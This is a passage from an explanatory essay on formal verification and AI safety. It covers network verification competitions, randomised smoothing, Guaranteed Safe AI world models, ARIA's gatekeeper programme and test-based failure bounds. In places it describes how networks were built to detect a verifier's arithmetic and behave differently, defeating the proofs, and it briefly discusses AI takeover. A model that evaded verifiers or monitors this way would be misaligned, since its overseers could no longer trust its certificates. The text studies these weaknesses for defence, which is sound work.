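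| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |

The counterexample confirmed a fault already suspected from simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

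These theorems are about the advice. Whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision also depends on the rest of the flight loop. But the theorems cover every point in a continuous region, which no number of simulated encounters can do.

### What the best tools can prove now

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight participating teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of these, Vibecheck, came second. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

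The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. The 2026 competition included 186 of them, among them the ones on which Reluplex had timed out, and three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on each of the first few dozen. Part of the improvement comes from running the leading tools on graphics processors, but much of it comes from better linear bounds.

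Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. However, each property concerns only small changes to one image, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Such a proof shows that the network gives the same answer for one picture of a dog and its near copies, but not that it can recognise dogs in general.

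A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another set of problems used much smaller image classifiers, and its creator deliberately included properties that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 1,000 seconds. The winner settled 38 of the 60 problems. The number of ReLUs that the allowed changes can switch on or off matters more than the number of weights, and a tiny change to a picture may switch very few.

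The verdicts are less trustworthy than the software proofs in Rocq or Lean. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict of "proved" usually comes without a proof that a small checker could examine. The whole verification tool is therefore in the trusted computing base, and these tools have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one, yet NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still had 94 answers that counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

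### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, a type of network built around a mechanism called attention. Attention lets each token (a word, part of a word, or patch of an image) draw on the others in proportion to a set of scores. Two operations make it hard to bound, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains. The scores come from multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, so they are not linear even in small regions. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights that add up to 1:

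$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}.$$

Changing one score changes every weight, so a tool can't handle the tokens one at a time.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved one part of this problem exactly. The task is to find the smallest possible value of $c_1a_1 + \dots + c_Ka_K$, given a range for each score, where $c_j$ measures how much token $j$ contributes to the correct answer. They proved that the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 65,536 combinations for 16 tokens. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest $c_j$ have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. A tool can therefore sort the tokens by $c_j$ and search only for the point where the scores switch from high to low, which leaves 17 candidates.

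They tested the method on small attention models that read images of handwritten digits. For a model that tells 0 from 1, with changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel, the share of correctly classified images with a proof of robustness rose from 20% to 78%. For a model that recognises all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. The remaining gap comes mostly from outside the softmax step. For example, the method treats the scores as independent even though they all depend on the same image, much as intervals treated $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated.

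One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses two vision transformers (transformers that take images as input), which are also tiny, with at most 76,000 weights. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly and have to withstand changes of 1/255 in each pixel. The overall winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200, but that number is hard to interpret because the benchmark's creators had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample. A tool that always returned "proved" would therefore also score 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

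Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 13 million times as many as the larger of those two vision transformers. Two other benchmarks in the competition include larger networks that contain transformers. These networks have up to 68 million weights but only four or five inputs. Language models may read hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with 16 or 49 in the digit models. Faster tools will narrow this gap, but closing it would take enormous improvements.

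Another approach is to prove things about a simpler substitute for the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that the type of transformer used in language models is equivalent to a structured recurrent network that reads a text token by token and keeps running totals. The method then approximates that network by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each string of symbols. Automata are much easier to analyse, but a theorem about the automaton is useful only if the automaton matches the model closely enough. The paper offers a test for this. Its formal guarantees so far cover only a restricted kind of transformer.

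### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), builds a new classifier around any image classifier without analysing the underlying network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

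Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that the original classifier answers "dog" on a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. The theorem is that the new classifier answers "dog" for every image closer to the original than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$.

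The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the same $p$. Changing the image by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d$. If $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "dog" answers can't fall far. It falls most if the boundary between "dog" and everything else is flat and at right angles to the movement. In that case the share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it works equally well for a network of any size.

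$p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and 99,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog". With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 0.57. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single colour value in one pixel can therefore change by more than half its full range. If every value changes equally, each can change by only about 0.0015, less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

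The certificate is therefore partly an estimate, because sampling may give too high a value for $p$ in up to 0.1% of repetitions. Certifying 10,000 images this way could produce up to ten invalid certificates on average. Large radii also require many copies. If the network labels all 100,000 copies "dog", the radius is still only 0.95, and a radius of 1.25 would take about 24 million copies, all labelled "dog". More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

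Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a ready-made image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. So the method works on large, accurate classifiers, which branch and bound mostly can't handle. Researchers have adapted it to text by masking or swapping random words instead of adding noise to pixels, but these certificates cover only a few changed words, so they don't protect against an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

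*Science of Safe AI* criticizes robustness research more broadly, including smoothing, for its narrow and artificial threat models. Vision systems have to deal with rain, fog and people who alter the scene, and a bound on the total change in pixel values doesn't describe any of these well.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these theorems treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of products in each layer, and different processors add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

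Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors in a network's arithmetic can make a robustness claim false. They adjusted images until a verification tool could only just certify the network as robust on them, then found changes within the supposedly safe range that made the real network give the wrong answer. Verification tools can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and restarted from the original equations if it was too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their theorems for real numbers, but their experiments mostly use ordinary computer arithmetic.

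VNN-COMP used to deal with rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the original property and the other about a slightly relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers began checking counterexamples against the exact input limits, using one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

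If the network's developer is honest, rounding is probably a minor problem. The errors are usually tiny, and a proof that leaves some margin, such as $y \le 0.29$ when the requirement is $y \le 0.3$, can absorb them. Some tools also round every bound outwards so that their own errors can't make a false claim look true. But an attacker who supplies the network can exploit rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every tool they tested was vulnerable. A proof therefore needs to cover the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network, just as the libraries' proofs cover one particular compiled file.

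### Nobody can yet specify a harmful answer

All of these proofs require a precise $X$ and $Y$. For an aircraft, "directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. For a chatbot, $Y$ would have to contain every harmless answer and no harmful one, and nobody knows how to write that set down. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. Harm also depends on the circumstances. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory, but may be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

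The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP shows how much a precise substitute can achieve. Its networks sort sentences into two classes. One network detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. To build the benchmark, variations of a sentence with the same meaning were generated, and a language model was used to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the lists.

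The winner settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. But it is hard to tell what these verdicts mean for real conversations. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a new way of asking the same question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, and the verified classifier has just one hidden layer of 128 units. The creators suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems, which is reasonable, though the guarantee would still apply only to boxes of numbers.

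Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Young treats the true answer to "is this harmful?" as a random variable $O$ and the AI's specification as another, $I$, and states that the information they share is always less than the information in the concept:

$$I(O; I) < H(O).$$

Here $H(O)$ measures how uncertain someone is about the true answer before seeing the specification. The inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains afterwards. This follows from Young's further assumption that harm is external to any specification, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove. Ambiguity alone isn't enough, since a perfect record of a coin toss contains all the information in the toss.

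The conclusion is still plausible. Doctors have argued for thousands of years about what counts as harm, as Young points out, and haven't arrived at a formula. But it can be worth proving that a system meets an incomplete specification. For example, the email gateway's rule prevents one way of causing harm, even though it doesn't define harm.

### What hardness results rule out

Even with a perfect specification, checking it can take too long. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLUs is NP-complete, which puts it among a large group of problems that all have fast general solutions or all have none. Nearly all computer scientists believe that they have none. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$q_1$ or $q_2$ or $q_3$", where each $q$ is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together.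 A single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This equals 1 if at least one $q$ is true and 0 if none are. A network that adds the results for $n$ clauses can output $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Young proves a similar result about a different problem, in which a system has to decide whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning. In a simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and finding a consistent interpretation is NP-complete. NP-completeness is about the worst cases, so Young goes too far in concluding that an AI can't reliably and exhaustively check whether it is following complex instructions. In VNN-COMP, four tools solved all 100 networks built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness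 does mean that no tool can guarantee a quick answer for every network, and the timeouts on the harder benchmarks suggest that this matters in practice.

People sometimes cite a stronger result, Rice's theorem, as proof that verifying AI is impossible. The theorem concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. For any program $P$ that sends no email, we could write a new program that runs $P$ and then sends one. The new program sends an email exactly when $P$ finishes, so the algorithm could tell whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

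Rice's theorem rules out a universal tester, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the 239 theorems of OSS-Verify, and sound methods that sometimes return "don't know". It doesn't apply to a single pass through a network of fixed size, because such a pass always finishes and a tool can, in principle, work through the finite number of ReLU cases. It becomes relevant when an AI agent can write and run arbitrary programs, since no method can correctly judge all of them. Even then, the operator can refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof, though this will also block some harmless programs.

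So a developer needs only a system that some method can verify, not a method that works for every system. How a network is built affects how hard it is to verify. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that have been rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function. Developers can also make networks easier to verify by training them to have tight bounds, which is called certified training.

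Training networks for verification makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks trained for verification on the same set. When the pixels may change by 2/255, one of these networks classifies 84% of the test images correctly and has a proof of robustness for 66%. When they may change by 8/255, the figures for the same design are 57% and 35%. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of the properties. To train a chatbot in the same way, a developer would also need a specification of what it must not say.

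## Proofs about what an AI system does in the physical world

Proving that two aircraft will miss each other, and not only that the ACAS Xu networks give the right advice, would require a mathematical description of the engines, the wind and the pilots. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should provide guarantees of this kind, which cover effects on the world as well as outputs. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A car's brakes are a much smaller example that shows how such a proof works and how it can mislead.

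### A proof that a car will stop

Suppose that an AI system drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The car moves at $v$ metres per second, the obstacle is $d$ metres ahead, and full braking takes $b$ metres per second off the speed every second. The car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so it can still stop in time as long as

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $b = 6$, the car needs about 33 metres.

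A simple controller between the AI and the pedals can keep this inequality true. Ten times a second, it calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later if the AI accelerated as hard as the engine allows. If the inequality would still hold, the AI keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the controller brakes. If the engine can add 2 m/s every second, a car at 20 m/s could cover 2.01 metres before the next check and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 34 metres to stop. So the controller brakes if the obstacle is less than about 36 metres away.

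The proof uses an invariant, like the proof about the email gateway. Define the margin $m = d - v^2/(2b)$, and assume that it isn't negative when the trip starts. While the AI drives, the controller's check keeps the margin from falling below zero. While the controller brakes, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $b$, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{b}\cdot b = 0,$$

and the margin stays the same. It therefore never becomes negative, which means that the car can't reach the obstacle while it is still moving. The proof assumes nothing about how the AI drives.

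On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car by only 3 m/s every second. The car then needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 33 metres from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because every step is valid, but the theorem assumes that the car slows by 6 m/s every second, so it doesn't apply here.

The engineers can fix this problem without knowing exactly how slippery the road is. If the real braking rate is $a$, the margin changes at a rate of $v(a/b - 1)$ during braking, which is never negative as long as $a$ is at least $b$. So a proof with $b = 3$ covers wet roads, dry roads and everything between, but it requires the car to keep 67 metres away even in dry weather. If the proof also has to cover ice, where $b$ might be 1, the distance grows to 200 metres, and few busy roads have that much room.

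### World model, specification and verifier

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has three components. The world model gives the possible consequences of whatever the AI does in the current situation. In the example, it consists of the equations of motion and the limit on braking. The specification classifies a course of events as acceptable or unacceptable. The verifier takes the world model, the specification and the AI system (or a single plan that the AI proposes), and tries to produce a certificate that the events will be acceptable. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, such as steering commands, and can't determine whether the resulting movement of the car would be harmful.

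A certificate can be a yes-or-no proof, like the one about the brakes, or a proven limit on a probability. Write $\pi$ for the AI system, $\varphi$ for the specification and $\mathcal{M}$ for a set of world models. The guarantee is then

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M},\quad \Pr_{t \sim M(\pi)}\left[\,t \text{ violates } \varphi\,\right] \le p,$$

where $t$ is a course of events that the model $M$ predicts for $\pi$. The probabilities inside each $M$ describe ordinary chance, such as a brake line failing. The set $\mathcal{M}$ deals with uncertainty that nobody can put a number on, often called Knightian uncertainty. Other drivers are a good example. Nobody can predict them accurately, but the modellers can list everything a driver might plausibly do and require the verifier to establish the limit for each possibility.

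Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones (2) or fully audited by experts (3) | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4), or no model because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
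| Specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges (1), or ordinary language that an AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with learned concepts (4), or AI-written rules with audited parts (5) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything that people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None (0), or increasingly thorough tests (1–5) | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | Searches with a known remaining gap (8), a sound limit on the probability of failure (9), or one with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

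They consider a verifier strong enough only at levels 8 to 10, which excludes nearly all current testing of AI models. Their scale for world models ranks using no world model highest, because the guarantee then holds whatever the world is like. The email gateway comes close to this, although its proof still assumes that no mail can bypass it. A single system can also use world models of different levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

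Specifications are sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "doesn't hit pedestrians" can be stated in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define "recognises pedestrians" in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is much harder for a general assistant, and that a precise substitute for "harm" may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Even the braking rule has this weakness, because a car that stops dead on a motorway keeps its distance from everything ahead but can be hit from behind.

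### Guarantees in the form of probabilities

A world model will often be unable to rule out an accident. Suppose braking was weaker than 6 m/s per second in about 1 of every 1,000 emergency stops measured on real roads, and the engineers put this rate into the model. The verifier can then prove that, in the model, the car crashes in at most 1 in 1,000 emergency stops. This bound depends on the measured braking rate, which has the same weaknesses as the email agent's leak rate. If the company starts selling the car in a rainier country, the bound may be far too low, even though the proof remains correct.

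The model may also be wrong in ways that its own probabilities don't include. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe relative to the model, then the system is actually safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For a controller that checks the car ten times a second, even when $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed minimum chance of safety falls to 96% after an hour of continuous driving and 42% after a day. The real chance may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm.

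Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that guarantees about the physical world will last for short periods at best. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, accepts that how long they can last is an open question and suggests renewing them. An operator would deploy the AI for a limited time, then shut it down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each proof is then easier because it covers fewer steps. But renewal slows the decline only if it includes checking the model against new observations, because errors accumulate just as before if the verifier keeps using the same faulty model. Somebody also has to estimate $\epsilon$, which is a judgment about how often a model is wrong.

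### Bengio's cautious predictor

Engineers can write a world model by hand if they know or control the environment, as they have done for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. A machine will have to learn those models from data, and learned models are prone to making wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

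Bengio's proposal is to keep many theories of the world instead of committing to the one that fits best. Each theory $T$ gets a weight $P(T \mid D)$, the probability that it is true given the data $D$. Before the AI takes an action $a$, the predictor averages over the theories:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T).$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the AI plans to start braking 40 metres from a stationary queue. The predictor gives 98% weight to the theory that the road is dry, in which case the car will stop in time, and 2% to the theory that it is wet, in which case the car will crash. The average probability of harm is 2%, which is far too high, so the system brakes earlier. A predictor that used only its best theory would have predicted no harm. A more cautious system could also reject any action that leads to harm under at least one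 reasonably plausible theory, whatever the average.

The average can also give a limit on the true probability of harm. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true theory, $T^*$. Dividing by the weight of that theory gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, T^*) \le \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid a, D)}{P(T^* \mid D)}.$$

If the average probability is 1 in 10,000 and the true theory has a weight of at least one tenth, the true probability is at most 1 in 1,000. To use this limit, we only need to know that the true theory has at least that much weight, not which theory it is. But if the true theory isn't among the candidates, its weight is zero and the average sets no limit on the true probability. A predictor that has theories about rain but none about spilled oil has the same limitation as the first braking proof.

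Computing the weights exactly is usually infeasible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating them, for example by training a neural network to propose theories in proportion to their weights. With enough training, the approximation should converge on the right answer. This is a much weaker guarantee than a proven limit, because nobody can tell from it how far off the current approximation is. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that such an estimate can miss whole groups of possibilities, and says only that it becomes more trustworthy with more computation.

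### Is a good enough world model possible?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that every guarantee of this kind is about a simplified model rather than the world. For example, the software on the spacecraft that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars was guaranteed to run correctly, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land. He adds that even with a perfect model, the verifier would need detailed data about the current state of everything relevant. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the method moves the hard part of the problem into the world model. The post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general point that proofs connect an implementation to its specification but don't connect the specification to the world.

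The defenders agree that no model is perfect, but reply that a model can be true without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that's true, a proof can use it, even though the model can't give the exact temperature. Setting $b$ to 3 works the same way. The model includes everything the real car might do and some things it wouldn't, which makes it a sound overapproximation.

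This also answers part of the objection about missing data. Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, points out that simulating a system step by step is only one way to prove something about it, and uses a weight on a spring as an example. A weight of mass $m$, at distance $x$ from its resting point and moving at speed $v$, has the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. If there is no friction, $E$ never changes, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. The proof doesn't need the weight's starting position or speed, only a limit on its energy.

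Springs and brakes obey simple laws, but much of what people worry about doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. They suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, the proof is about a program that compares each order with the list, and it needs hardly any biology. A proof that the machine never makes anything dangerous would need a model, which nobody has, of what every possible sequence does in a living body. Laboratories that use AI to plan experiments and robots to run them have the same difficulty with chemistry. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for such laboratories, calls for specialists in formal methods to work with chemists and biologists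 on models that accurately capture the relevant dangers. So Dickson's objection is strong against broad claims about living things but much weaker against narrow claims about machines.

The framework's defenders also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An expert can object to the assumption that $b = 6$, and a monitor in the car can detect that the wheels are slipping. But a proof covers only the conditions that the modellers thought of, whereas a company that tests its cars on public roads all winter will encounter rain even if nobody planned for it.

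Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that dangerous AI would show that good world models are possible. An AI system could take over only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions. On this argument, if the AI can predict the world well enough to be dangerous, a verifier can have a model good enough to stop it. This doesn't quite follow. An AI system can correct its mistakes as it acts, while a proof has to cover them in advance. The AI also needs to predict only the plan it has chosen, whereas the safety model has to cover every plan the AI might propose. People also have to be able to trust the safety model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, which is why they would rather list what people might do than predict it.

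Part of the dispute is about how much the framework promises. Dickson says that using formal models to roughly estimate failure rates would be much more reasonable, and that he objects to the claim that proofs can guarantee a failure rate of zero. The reply is that this is a false choice, because a proven limit of, say, 1% lies between a rough estimate and a guarantee of zero. That's correct, but the 1% is only as reliable as the numbers in the model, so in practice it may be close to what Dickson would accept. The disagreement with *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is larger, because the paper calls proofs that AI systems meet human requirements the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities or better).

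Omohundro's main answer, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that engineers should design systems so that people can prove them safe, instead of looking for proofs about existing systems. The designers in the braking example did this by adding a controller that they could prove something about, because nobody could prove much about the AI that drives the car. Designers can also choose where the car operates. A shuttle that runs only on a dry indoor track needs only a short world model to describe its surroundings accurately, but the model for a car on public roads has to cover weather, other drivers and possibly criminals, none of which the designers control. Omohundro accepts that the analysis has to cover all of these levels, including attackers who take over several vehicles to block a road, though nobody has yet shown how to model such attackers. He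 also expects that manufacturers will have to publish machine-checkable certificates.

### ARIA's programme and what it has built

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks each action the AI proposes before it is carried out.

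ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for specialised machine learning but cancelled the grant, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better tools for those models to use. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper and now directs the programme, gives a second reason in its revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper in time to matter had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

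The tools are meant to extend proofs from software to physical systems. Even the braking example combines continuous motion with a program that runs ten times a second, and a realistic version would add random weather and a neural network. Engineers normally describe each of these in a different mathematical language. ARIA is paying researchers to develop a common language, a database in which many AI agents can build models and proofs at the same time, and ways for people to review the assumptions.

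ARIA also wants to make more use of certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The margin $m$ is a simple one. Once it is written down, a few lines of algebra show that the car is safe. No one could write such a formula by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI might train a second network to play the same role. A small, trusted program would then check that the second network has the required properties. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes the general approach, in which AI systems produce evidence along with their results so that others can verify them. As with proofs in Lean or Rocq, people don't have to trust the AI that found the certificate, but they do have to trust the equations for the grid.

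Little has been published on proofs about physical systems. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices among the areas for later work, but the plan mostly describes what ARIA hopes to achieve and names no physical system that the programme has already verified. Its main precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which testers attacked real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, and verified components such as the seL4 kernel held up. This is impressive evidence that the proofs were useful, though they covered the helicopter's software and not its flight. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as a sign that simple models can be good enough. The researchers trained the robot entirely in simulation, and represented the soft rubber of its bat, the hardest part to model, with three extra springs.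 It won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all of the beginners but none of the advanced players. But nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs, and a modelling error would do much more harm in a medical device than in a table-tennis match.

ARIA's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model can be a description of a computer. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the projects ARIA funds, in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere are building software that runs language models for many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs of its correctness. A fault in such software could let one customer see another's queries or let an attacker shut the service down. The proofs would help to prevent this, but they wouldn't cover what the models write. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities*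 (2026) recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI and ranks it ninth in importance among its priorities.

The choice of cybersecurity makes sense given how the field has developed. In his comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and he predicted that this would lead to a surge in safety applications. The forecast about proofs was right, as the work on xv6 and Signal shows, but the applications have come mainly where people already had a good model of the system, such as the published definition of a processor. No comparable definition exists for a wet road or a human cell, and a better theorem prover can't supply the measurements needed to write one. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and Ammann leaves open how quickly its methods will spread from software to other kinds of engineering.

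## Failure probabilities from testing, operation and expert judgement

Measurement or judgment has to supply the share of emergency stops in which a car's brakes are weaker than expected. The same is true of the failure rate of any part that no proof covers, such as the language model in the email agent. How much a measurement can show depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### The rule of three

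The best possible test result is a series of trials without a single failure. Suppose that the email agent leaks confidential data on each task with probability $p$, independently of its other tasks. The chance that it completes $n$ tasks without a leak is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence, look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

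The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Randomised smoothing certificates depend on the same kind of bound.

If the agent completes 10,000 trial tasks without a leak, its leak rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.03%. At 10 million tasks a day, that would mean up to 3,000 leaks daily. To support its claim of fewer than 1 leak in 10,000 tasks, the company would need 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials in total if one leak occurred.

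The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, so it means little if the company can repeat the procedure until it likes the result. Suppose the company tests ten versions of the agent on 10,000 tasks each, and every version has a true leak rate of 0.03%. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing with no leaks, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A customer who hears only about that version will think the agent is safer than it is.

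### One failure in a billion hours

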